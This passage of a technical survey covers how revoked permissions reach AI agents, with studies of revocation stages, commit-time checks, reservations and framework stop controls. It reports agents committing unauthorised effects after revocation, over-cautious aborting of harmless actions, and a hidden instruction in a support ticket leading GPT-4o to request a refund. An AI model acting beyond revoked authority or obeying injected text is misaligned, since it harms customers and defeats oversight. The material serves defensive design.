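The MESI protocol, a standard solution, gives each copy one of four states. Parakhin matches each to a state of a permission:

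- Modified: the processor has changed the data. The agent may pass the permission on.
- Exclusive: no other cache has a copy. The agent is the only holder.
- Shared: several caches have copies. Several agents hold the permission.
- Invalid: the processor must fetch the data again. The permission is revoked.

A message that invalidates every copy works like a revocation message. Some graphics processors let copies expire after a set time, as a lease does. Others use *release consistency*, in which a processor works from its own copy and updates it only at agreed synchronisation points. The use limit is based on this idea, with a synchronisation point after every n uses.

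The comparison with MESI is useful for finding designs but weaker as a source of guarantees. The wiring inside a computer ensures that an invalidation arrives, while a message to a distant gateway may never arrive. Permissions can also be used up or expire, and MESI has no equivalent for either. Parakhin checked the match by listing the transitions one by one, without a machine-checked proof, and claims only that the two systems operate alike within limits on how stale a copy can be.

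The harm also differs, because programs written for release consistency are meant to tolerate old values between synchronisation points, whereas a refund paid under a revoked grant is unauthorised no matter when the next check comes. The bound of 50 does not restrict which 50 actions a hijacked agent would choose. Revocation also cannot undo the agent's earlier reads of customer records.

### Six stages of a revocation

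All four bounds assume that the revocation eventually takes effect, and the supervisor needs to know when it has. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The approval system marks the grant as cancelled |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed message for delivery | The cancellation is in the outgoing queue |
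| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The sender gets a success code |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message | The cancellation is on the receiver's disk |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the denial and sent a receipt | Both gateways confirm that they now refuse refunds |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period | The payment ledger has no refund under the old grant |

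A revocation is complete when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The evidence for C5 has to come from the service where the effects happen, because a faulty gateway might report a denial but still let the call through. Completion covers only the listed gateways and calls, over the chosen period. The script that sent a $90 refund with the shop's own key wouldn't be on the list, and cancelling the agent's grant wouldn't stop it.

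Many products report success at C2 or C3. Liu and colleagues prove that no evidence up to C3 can establish completion, using two possible histories:

1. In the first, the receiver stores the message and passes it to every gateway. The gateways deny every call.
2. In the second, everything is the same up to the moment when the receiver stores the message. Then the link to one gateway fails. That gateway keeps its old copy and allows a call, which takes effect.
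3. A program that looks only at evidence up to C3 has identical information in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both.
4. If it answers "complete", it is wrong about the second history. If it answers "not complete", it can't confirm the first.

More acknowledgements of the same kind don't help, because they would also be identical in both histories. The program needs evidence from the gateways and the services, or a guarantee about how the gateways behave, which a lease can provide. If every copy lasts five minutes and no server will renew it, the shop knows that all copies will have expired after five minutes, provided the gateways enforce expiry and their clocks are right.

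### The 16-host experiment

To show the second history on real machines, Liu and colleagues rented 16 servers from Amazon. One ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server, which sent signed revocation messages to two receivers. Each receiver passed them on to four gateways. The gateways controlled a file service and a database. The researchers counted effects by inspecting the files and database rows directly.

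Each trial had three phases with the same 225 calls. Both receivers stored the revocation in every phase. In the fault phase, a network rule on the second receiver blocked its messages to its own four gateways and left all other traffic alone. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule.

| Phase | Receivers that stored the revocation | Gateways that enforced it | Calls that took effect |
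|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 225 |

Both receivers had returned a success code to Keycloak while four gateways were still letting calls through. These counts were the same in all 30 trials and in 30 more on a second set of servers.

The experiment's design fixed the share of 49.78% in advance. The researchers assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the four gateways they deliberately cut off, so exactly those calls went through. The 60 identical trials repeat one demonstration and are not independent measurements. The researchers acknowledge that the trials don't indicate how often such a link fails in practice. They also wrote the receivers, the gateways and the software that translated a Keycloak session into a grant. In a smaller test, they replaced the gateways' decision software and the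 fault mechanism with independently maintained products, and 112 calls again took effect.

A second delivery route doesn't necessarily provide a backup. In another test, one receiver asked Keycloak for its messages, and its gateway then denied all 225 calls. But once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed message, Keycloak no longer treats that message as pending, so asking for it wouldn't return it. Liu and colleagues suggest either starting a repair when a gateway's receipt is missing or keeping the message pending until all the receipts have arrived.

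### A live agent after revocation

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, while an actual agent may change course when a gateway refuses it. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the agent from the MCPMark benchmark, using gpt-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks. They revoked its permission just after its first tool call finished and let it continue. Each task ran twice with full enforcement and twice with partial delivery, in which the receivers stored the revocation but the tools stayed open. Another 20 runs had no revocation.

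With full enforcement, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of the 20 runs. The gateway denied them all, and none took effect. With partial delivery, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 of the 20 runs. All of them reached the tools, and 145 changed a file or the database. Four of these 20 runs changed nothing, because the agent stopped early or made only calls that altered no data.

The gap between 31 and 344 calls is partly due to refused agents soon giving up, so the figures don't measure the rate of harm per attempt. The agent also performed poorly, passing the benchmark's check in only four of 60 runs. The test does show that an agent keeps using a permission its issuer has cancelled if it receives no refusal.

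For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new calls until the receipts arrive, switching to a fresh check on every call, or ending the affected tasks. They also built a monitor that combines the evidence and reports a revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated, and a late receipt can't erase a violation. They tested it on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that accepted C3 falsely reported completion in seven cases, and a rule that accepted C4 did so in five. The monitor made no false reports of completion, but its developers had written the cases and made this comparison afterwards. The monitor took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways, and a fast agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

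### Two hypotheses that failed

The simulation of 1,000 gateways also tested whether a more thorough design would stay within a cap of 8.1 messages per gateway, which the researchers had set beforehand. This design sent each revocation directly, let gateways send one another any messages they had missed, and kept a readable log.

| Share of paths blocked | Design | Calls allowed after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway |
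|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Message with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Reading a log every 10 seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Message with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Reading a log every 10 seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 |

The repair design exceeded the cap and failed the test when half the paths were blocked. The cap is somewhat arbitrary, and many organisations would accept 3.5 extra messages to prevent about 49 unauthorised calls. The test also put leases and per-use checks at a disadvantage, because it required an explicit revocation event and evidence for auditors, which those designs don't produce. All ten designs were simplified models, so none of the figures describe a real product.

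The other hypothesis was that a "risk-aware" allocation would improve two measures of harm by at least 30% over a uniform one. Liu and colleagues tested it on records from 204 runs of MCPMark tasks. Both measures were slightly worse under the risk-aware allocation. On the main measure, the difference was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.53. Because that interval includes zero, the data don't establish that the risk-aware allocation was worse. They kept the failed result and did not change the method to get a better one.

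## Checking permission at the moment an action takes effect

A refund can go through after its approval is revoked, even if the gateway's copy of the grant is up to date, because the refund takes effect some time after the gateway allows it. In the earlier example of the queued $40 refund, the agent reads its approval and sends the request at 14:25, the supervisor cancels at 14:30, and the request reaches the payment company at 14:35. The order, the amount and the card haven't changed, so a service that checks only those details pays the refund and reports success. Withdrawing the agent's credential at 14:30 wouldn't stop the refund because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, only the service that executes a submitted request can still prevent its effect.

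*Mind the Gap* (2025), an early study of this problem in language-model agents, tried to narrow the gap from the agent's side by rewriting prompts, watching for risky sequences of tool calls, and combining some pairs of calls into a single tool. Together, these measures cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*.

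A grant can also go out of date even if nobody has revoked it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a session that reads a file and queues a change for approval. Another session then commits a newer version of the file, and the approved change overwrites it. Comparing version numbers just before writing doesn't fully solve this, because another session can commit a change between the comparison and the write.

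### The rule

Santos-Grueiro calls his remedy *commit-time authorisation*. At least one complete, current justification must cover the exact effect when the service commits it. A justification is the full set of evidence behind one approval, which can include all five kinds of evidence described earlier. If σ is the state of the world at the commit point and c is the exact effect, the service may commit c only if

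some justification J is valid for (σ, c).

Here, σ is the state at 14:35, when the refund takes effect, not at 14:25, when the agent read its approval.

Peng and Wu (2026) arrived at a similar rule for agents that share a limit in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. The outcome must be one that could have resulted from running the actions one at a time, in some order, with each action allowed by the state immediately before it. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. If both checks run before either transfer, both pass and the team's total reaches 11. Because the transfers come from different accounts, a database that checks only for conflicting changes to the accounts won't detect the problem.

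In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Two systems that checked first and acted afterwards committed about 80 transfers on average. Every system that tied the check to the transfer committed exactly 50.

### How CommitGate works

Santos-Grueiro implements the rule in CommitGate. In the simplest case, one service holds both the approvals and the data they protect. For example, the shop might pay the refund as store credit and keep both the approvals and the customers' balances in one of its own services.

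1. The agent asks to refund $40 on order 1174 and passes on the identifiers of any approvals that might cover it. Each is a *candidate*.
2. An adapter, a small trusted program written for this service, collects the signed evidence about each candidate from its owners.
3. CommitGate goes through the candidates in order. It checks that no required evidence is missing, that the signatures are genuine and all the evidence names the same approval, that the facts still hold, and that the approval covers this exact refund.
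4. If no candidate passes, CommitGate refuses the refund and records whether evidence was missing or no longer valid. If one passes, it sends the request to the store-credit service with all the candidates.
5. The service locks its records, repeats the selection, and either adds the credit or refuses. Only then does it release the lock.

If the supervisor cancels between steps 3 and 5, the service finds no live approval and refuses. A cancellation that arrives while the service holds the lock must wait until after the refund, so it can't take effect between the check and the write. The service repeats the whole selection because the approval CommitGate chose may have lapsed while another still covers the refund. If the service checked only the chosen approval, it would refuse a valid refund.

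Santos-Grueiro tested the design on three small systems with 24 scripted cases, half of them unauthorised. With no guard, the systems applied all 12 unauthorised effects. Checking the resource just before writing still let nine through, including all three in which authority ended between the check and the write. A service that checked everything as part of the write applied none, with or without CommitGate in front of it. The safety therefore comes from step 5, while CommitGate adds early refusals, an explanation of what was wrong, and selection logic that several services can share.

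A check at the commit point must also cover the right facts. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in a security benchmark and simulated changes between each action's proposal and its execution. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid.

| What the system checked | Invalid actions committed | Valid actions committed |
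|---|---|---|
| Everything, but only before the change | 100% | 100% |
| At commit, only the action itself | 61% | 100% |
| At commit, only the permission and related state | 39% | 100% |
| At commit, both | 0% | 100% |

The full check did worse on a broader set of 2,560 attacks by other researchers. It committed invalid effects in 25% of them, mostly because the attacks changed facts it didn't represent, such as where data came from. A gate that Shu modelled on Santos-Grueiro's did so in 45%. Santos-Grueiro fairly objects that Shu's version used a different policy and service, but a shop could also write a policy that leaves out something important.

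### When the approval belongs to another service

The lock in step 5 works because one service controls both the approval and the money. If the refund goes to the customer's card, the payment company can lock its own ledger, but it can't stop a supervisor from cancelling an approval in the shop's system. It could ask the shop just before paying, but the supervisor might cancel while the answer is on its way.

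Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use grant for one exact effect. The approval system checks the approval that CommitGate selected and then issues the reservation. The reservation specifies the original grant, the exact refund, the order version, the policy version, an expiry time and a unique number. The payment company checks the reservation, marks its number as used and pays the refund in one indivisible step.

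A reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, then

time from issue to payment ≤ τ + 2ε.

Suppose a reservation lasts ten seconds and the clocks are accurate to within half a second. The approval system issues the reservation at 14:29:55, and the supervisor cancels the refund at 14:30:00. If the approval system's clock is half a second fast, it sets the expiry at 14:30:05.5. If the payment company's clock is half a second slow, it reads 14:30:05.5 when the true time is 14:30:06. The refund can therefore go out up to six seconds after the cancellation. This delay can reach 11 seconds if the supervisor cancels just after the approval system issues the reservation.

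Only one refund can go through on each reservation, however fast the agent works. Santos-Grueiro counts such a late refund as authorised because the reservation is itself an unexpired grant, but the supervisor may disagree. A shop that needs cancellations to take effect immediately would have to use reservations it can recall or a commit that both services carry out together, and either option requires more coordination.

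In a test with separate approval and ticket services, Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with simpler defences over 300 runs. Checking only the ticket's version missed every revoked approval, since the ticket hadn't changed. Asking both services again caught approvals that had already been revoked but missed those revoked after the services had answered. Reservations caught both. In all these runs, the revocation came before the approval system issued the reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested a revocation during a reservation's lifetime only in a scripted case. The reservation was issued at tick 10 and its approval was revoked at tick 11, but the reservation still worked at tick 12 and failed only at tick 13.

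### Choosing how long a reservation lasts

A short reservation limits late payments but may expire before the agent can use it. When 16 workers ran as separate programs and wrote to different records, about 96% of their writes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. When one program ran all 16 workers, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use each reservation. The shop should measure its own delays before choosing τ.

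A longer reservation doesn't help when several agents want to change the same record. The first write gives the record a new version number, but the other reservations still refer to the old one, so those writes fail. With 16 workers, one write succeeded and 15 failed, even with a ten-second reservation.

The checks are fast. Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than 1 millisecond on average to the complete path, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds including the reservation. Putting the two services on separate cloud machines added another 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds. Both programs check permissions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much time checking adds over not checking at all.

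Peng and Wu use a different kind of reservation, which sets aside part of a budget while a person decides. In their test, some transfers waited one second for a simulated approval while others competed for the same money. When the system only rechecked the budget after the approval, another transfer had always taken the money, so every approval was useless. Setting the money aside preserved every approval. A shop with a daily refund limit would face the same choice whenever a supervisor takes an hour to answer a refund request.

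The reply to a reserved payment can also get lost. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats a missing receipt as an unknown outcome and refuses a new ticket for an operation whose idempotency key the service has already used. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, allow one replacement only with certified evidence that the original had no effect and can no longer take effect. Without such a rule, an agent that requested a new reservation after a timeout could turn one approval into two payments.

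All of this requires the service that makes the payment to accept and check reservations. Peng and Wu acknowledge that their system can't guarantee anything the service behind it doesn't enforce, and they leave a protocol for outside services to future work. If the payment company doesn't accept reservations, the shop can run the final check in its own program that sends the payment request. A cancellation that arrives after that program sends the request is too late, unless the payment company offers a way to cancel.

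### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to verify two main results. Every effect that the service commits has a valid justification at that moment. Every reservation works at most once, only for the effect it names, and no later than τ + 2ε after its issue. The proofs assume that

- every protected effect passes through the service that checks it
- the check and the write are one indivisible step
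- the policy names every fact that matters
- the owners of the evidence sign honest statements and never reuse an approval's identifier
- for reservations, the clocks stay within ε of the true time.

The Lean files include examples of what goes wrong without some of these assumptions. An effect can occur without authority if a service applies an earlier decision after a revocation, or if a write bypasses the service. The script that sent a $90 refund with the shop's own key is an example of such a bypass.

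The proofs are about a mathematical model, not the Python programs in the experiments. They don't cover crash recovery, for example, so a service could still lose its list of used reservations in a crash and accept one twice. The two reservation prototypes also don't fully meet the honesty assumption. In one, the evidence records the version of the ticket that the agent read, but the proof requires the version that was current when the approver gave permission. The two versions were the same in the experiment, but they might differ in a real system.

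### How five models responded to a change

Santos-Grueiro also studied what agents do when their permission changes during a task. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each worked on 18 tasks that changed records on local services. Their instructions were to make a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held.

When the agent's first preparation step or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. In some runs the agent got no signal. In others it received a factual notice along with the result of its preparation, or had a status tool it could query at any time. Each model had 36 runs with each kind of signal on services that didn't check the permission themselves. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised effect.

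| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it queried the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 |

Fable's counts aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's interface refused many of its runs as possible cyber misuse. The refusals depended on the task, so the remaining runs aren't a random sample. In those runs, Fable completed the task without authority in 17 of 22 with no signal, 0 of 23 with a notice and 17 of 27 with the status tool.

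The counts without a signal overstate how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's ordinary tools could reveal the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, rereading a record would have revealed it, but Gemma went ahead in 13, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8.

Notices worked well when they arrived in time. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation, before the notice could reach it. Santos-Grueiro also compared 22 pairs of runs in which Qwen behaved identically until the change and the notice came before any write. In these pairs, unauthorised completions fell from 14 to three.

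The status tool helped mainly GPT, because the other models seldom used it after the change. The shop would do better to put a cancellation in the next tool result than to expect the agent to check for it. Each synthetic task ran only once in each condition, and the instructions stated the permission rule. Agents without that instruction may do worse.

When the services checked permission, they applied no unauthorised effects, as the design guarantees. Each model had 108 runs with a change, and in 42 of them it could still finish properly, for instance by preparing the change again with current information. GPT finished properly in 30 of those 42, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable did so in all 29 that its provider didn't refuse.

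### Publishing code after a revocation

A longer test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each model fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested the code and published it. A release service outside the agent's reach held separate permissions to publish to production, where users would receive the code, and to staging, a trial area. The instructions named a status command and told the agent to publish to staging if it lost approval for production.

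In some runs, the release service revoked the production grant after the agent had read it, without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four such runs in which the service checked only that the code and its destination were the expected ones. All 12 publications went to production despite the revocation, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the grant as part of publishing, it blocked all 12. It still allowed all 12 publications in runs where it had not revoked the grant.

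After a refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. None had run the status command before first trying to publish. The staging result depends partly on the instructions, which told the agents exactly what to do after losing approval. Qwen and Gemma published nothing in 30 of their 32 runs, mostly because they hit errors or the request limit, so the test shows little about how they respond to a revocation.

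### Approvals that the agent can't recheck

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. In the version Santos-Grueiro tested, it runs the call after approval without checking whether anything has changed in the meantime. The model doesn't get another turn between the approval and the action, so it couldn't respond even if it were notified of a change.

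He set up 25 sessions with five models so that somebody would change a ticket or its permission while a call was waiting. In the 23 sessions that reached that point, LangChain applied all 28 waiting writes without authority. In matching sessions with one check added before the tool and another inside the ticket service, the system refused all 28. In the 20 sessions with these checks that didn't use Qwen, the agents always reread the ticket after a refusal, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

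The agent's own actions can cause the same problem. In another case, all five models sent two approved changes together to the same ticket. The first change gave the ticket a new version number, so the second approval no longer matched the ticket's current version. LangChain applied the second change for every model, while the protected version refused it every time.

### Telling the agent and stopping the effect

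Telling an agent that its permission has ended can also make it too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the models had to commit or abort after reading a record, with no chance to recheck anything. When the record carried a warning that it was no longer valid, Gemma and Sonnet committed none of 215 actions and GPT committed four. But GPT aborted all 54 harmless actions that carried no warning, and Gemma and Sonnet aborted more than half of them. Qwen committed all the harmless actions and 207 of the 215 that carried a warning.

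Agents judge whether a request is permitted more accurately when a trusted system gives them the current decision. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 16 pairs of cases. The people and their permissions were the same in both cases of a pair, but a revocation should block the request in only one. Given a short extract of past events, each model answered both cases correctly in at most two pairs. When also given the permission system's current decision, each did so in 15 or 16.

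A model can still propose the wrong action, and then only the service can stop it. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues ran the same tasks with a permission check that could only advise and with one that could block actions. The model's decisions were no better with the blocking check, and it made eight unauthorised attempts under each. All eight took effect with the advisory check and none with the blocking one.

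The supervisor may also cancel after the agent's last turn, when a notice can no longer change what the agent does. A shop should therefore rely on the service's check to stop a cancelled refund. The shop should still notify the agent, so that the agent doesn't email the customer that the money is on its way.

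## Stopping work that is already delegated, queued or paused

A supervisor who loses confidence in the support agent at 14:30 may stop its program, but work the agent has already arranged can continue without it. By then, the agent may have handed ten refunds to a second agent, put another in a queue and set a timer to retry a failed one at 15:00. *Delegation* means passing some or all of a grant to another agent or process. It is particularly hard to undo because the second agent may have passed part of the work on again.

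### What a stopped program leaves behind

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the word *carrier* for anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority. The shop might find five kinds of carrier after stopping its agent.

| Carrier | Example | What ends its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | A second agent working through ten refunds | Withdrawing its share of the grant and any share it passed on |
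| Queue entry | A refund waiting to go out | A refusal by the queue or the payment company |
| Timer | A retry set for 15:00 | Disabling the timer and refusing anything it has already started |
| Derived credential | An access token obtained with the agent's refresh token | Cancellation by the issuer, or expiry |
| Prepared operation | A payment that the payment company has reserved but not completed | A permission check when the company completes it |

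Each of the usual signs of a successful stop covers only part of this list. If the program has exited, the shop knows only that this one program has ended. Cancelling a token doesn't necessarily stop a payment already reserved with it, because the payment company may not check the token again. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can continue delegated work after the agent that delegated it has changed its plan, and that saved copies of data can outlast the permission to read the original.

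### What cancelling a task promises

Both main protocols for long-running agent work let a caller cancel a task. MCP Tasks covers requests to tools, and A2A (Agent-to-Agent) covers work that one agent gives another. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP treats cancellation as an "eventually consistent" change to the task's recorded state, so different parts of the system may show different states for a while. A2A specifies an attempt to cancel but doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped.

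These guarantees are weak, but a protocol can't provide much stronger ones, because the agent at the other end may have already paid the refund or passed part of the job to a service that can't cancel it. How much a revocation can still prevent depends on how far the work has progressed.

| Stage | What may exist | What revocation can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A request that nobody has accepted | Everything, usually by discarding the request |
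| Accepted | An entry in a queue that survives a restart | The effect, if the queue or the payment company refuses the entry |
| Executing | Sub-tasks, delegated credentials, some finished effects | Only the remaining effects, and only if someone finds every sub-task and credential |
| Committed | The payment | Nothing, so the shop has to compensate |

A task that is about to finish may complete before it can be cancelled. The outcome depends on whether the payment company processes the task or the cancellation first, so the shop can't work it out from when it requested the cancellation. If the payment company's reply is also lost, the shop still has to find out whether the task was completed or cancelled.

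### Four things an operator expects from a stop button

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the controls inside popular agent frameworks do what their names suggest. Most frameworks let a developer pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. Khan turned the expectations behind these controls into four clauses:

- Approval: while a run waits for a decision, none of its gated effects takes place.
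- Rejection: an effect that a person rejects never takes place.
- Resumption: when the run continues, each effect takes place at most once.
- Cancellation and timeouts: once the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further effect of that run takes place.

No vendor promises these clauses as a specification. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and common advice to developers. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch with what operators expect and does not settle whether any of them is a bug.

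The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model. Each workflow logged exactly when an effect happened, so each test had a yes-or-no result.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Resuming repeated an earlier effect | Effect landed after cancellation | Effect landed after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
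| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reported the timeout only after the effect |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. The other five frameworks all failed the first test. Suppose the support agent requests two actions in one step: a $400 refund that needs approval, and an email telling the customer that the money is coming. The framework pauses the refund branch while the other branch sends the email. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer has already read the message. In Khan's traces, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control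 to the program that could deliver a decision, so a faster supervisor wouldn't help.

To find the limits of this leak, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause. All 577 effects in the same step as the pause went ahead. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step went ahead, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same path. A developer who places every consequential action after the approval therefore avoids the leak in LangGraph, but this is harder when the model chooses several tool calls at once.

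The other failures depend on programming details that an operator would rarely know about. When LangGraph resumes a paused step, it restarts the step from the beginning, so an email sent just before the pause is sent again, as its documentation warns. The three frameworks that passed this test save completed work instead of repeating it. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control while it waits, but not one already running in its own thread, so a cancellation may stop a tool in one configuration but not the same tool in another.

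Temporal, which records each completed step of a long process, also avoided the repeated effect. It still ran the parallel action during the wait, though its documentation never suggests that it wouldn't. A Temporal task that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped. Without progress reports, the same task completed its effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation.

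### How often agents trigger the leak

The leak can occur only when a model requests a consequential action in the same turn as something else. Khan ran four models 300 times each on three tasks that had led to such requests in an earlier study. Whenever a model made one, the test program ran the consequential action in LangGraph on a branch parallel to an approval pause.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
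|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Every run with the pattern leaked. The scripted tests had already shown that LangGraph runs whatever sits beside the pause, and the test program always put the action there, so Khan doesn't present this as a surprise. The models affected only how often the pattern came up. On the earlier study's full set of ten tasks, which Khan had written to give the pattern a chance to appear, GPT-4o produced it in 14% of runs and Claude in 4%.

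In τ-bench's ordinary customer-service episodes, by contrast, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes in nine of its 52 turns with consequential actions, and Claude never did.

Whether an agent requests consequential steps together depends on the task as well as the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs, each with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and announcing it, it requested both steps together in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause this behavior. A support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund led GPT-4o to request steps together in 95 of 100 runs, but had this effect in none of the runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

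There is little public evidence that this leak has caused harm. Khan collected 13 reports of related failures from the frameworks' issue trackers, and no user reported a parallel action running while they were deciding. Some users may not have noticed it happening. The reports are better evidence of repeated effects and failed cancellations.

### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options when one branch needs approval. It can make the others wait, which gives up some speed. It can let them run, which is the leak. Or it can send each effect through a separate checkpoint that takes the pending decision into account. Khan's fix, SoundGate, is such a checkpoint and runs as a separate program outside the framework.

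A short piece of code around each tool submits every effect to SoundGate before carrying it out. The submission names the run, an idempotency key for the effect and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then applies five rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
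4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the example, SoundGate would hold both the refund and the email until the supervisor decided, provided the developer had marked both as needing approval. An unmarked email would still go out, because the rules don't take into account whether the run is paused. The rules also depend on the mark staying the same. In an early version, an agent could resubmit a held effect as needing no approval and get it released, and a later approval could then release it a second time. Khan found this error through random testing and fixed it.

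With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and it blocked each kind of violation Khan had found in the six frameworks. It also let legitimate work through. In 20 τ-bench retail episodes with automatic approval, it released all 20 changes the agent submitted. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. The delay rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds if SoundGate saves each decision to disk before it answers, which a shop would want because a restart would otherwise erase the list of effects already released.

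All of this works only if every effect passes through the gate. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to find every tool that can change something, and one forgotten tool bypasses all five rules. Khan therefore also tested operating-system restrictions that let a tool's process connect only to SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Files and memory shared with other programs need separate restrictions, and a real refund, once released, would still need a permitted route to the payment company.

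Like any gateway, SoundGate can't take back an effect it has released. A cancellation also specifies only one run, so a second agent working under its own run identifier keeps working unless another record links the two runs.

### A worker with two grants

Recording that connection raises a new problem, because a second agent may be working for more than one person. In Zhu and Wang's main example, two independent grants, A and B, authorize a remote worker. Here, A could come from a returns supervisor and B from a warehouse manager. Work under A has put a message in a queue and reserved an operation with an outside provider. The shop then withdraws A. It receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded, cancels the first token and confirms that the local program has exited. But the queue still holds the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a payment.

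The shop has to keep the worker but stop the work that relied on A, unless that work has another basis. Revoking everything that descends from A, including the worker, would stop valid work, because the warehouse manager never withdrew B. Leaving the worker alone because B still covers it would let the queued message go ahead on A's authority, even though the supervisor has withdrawn A.

Zhu and Wang allow the second option through a *rebind*. In one indivisible step, the system checks that a current grant other than A is enough for this exact work, records that grant as the new basis and issues a single-use receipt. The rebind can't expand the work, so a $40 refund can't become a $60 one. The system lists each minimal set of grants that would be enough. If {A} and {B} are each enough for a refund, it can continue under B after A is lost. If the only set is {A, B}, meaning that the refund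 needed both people's permission, losing A ends it. Any agent that the worker has delegated work to needs its own rebind or has to be included in the same step.

### What the permission system has to remember

To decide whether the worker keeps its access, the shop needs to know where that access came from. A list of current permissions isn't enough, as Choi and colleagues show with two versions of an office. In both, an organisation gives agent 1 permission to export data, and agent 1 passes it to agent 2. In the second version, the organisation has also given agent 2 the permission directly. The list of permissions is the same in both versions, but when the organisation revokes agent 1's grant, agent 2 keeps its access only in the second.

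They prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very fast. Suppose a supervisor gives a permission to agent 1, which passes it to agent 2, which passes it to agent 3.

1. Everyone in the chain has access, and each can reach all those further along it.
2. Add any of three shortcuts: supervisor to agent 2, supervisor to agent 3, or agent 1 to agent 3. Nobody's current access changes, and nor does who can reach whom.
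3. Each shortcut may be present or absent, so eight different sets of grants look the same today.
4. Future revocations tell them apart. If agent 1 withdraws its grant to agent 2, then agent 2 still has access only if the supervisor's shortcut exists.

With N agents there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and so

2^(N(N − 1)/2)

sets of grants that look identical now but can require different decisions later. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion. Telling them apart takes only 45 bits, less than six bytes, so an ordinary database can easily store the difference. The danger is that someone replaces the record of grants with a summary that leaves it out.

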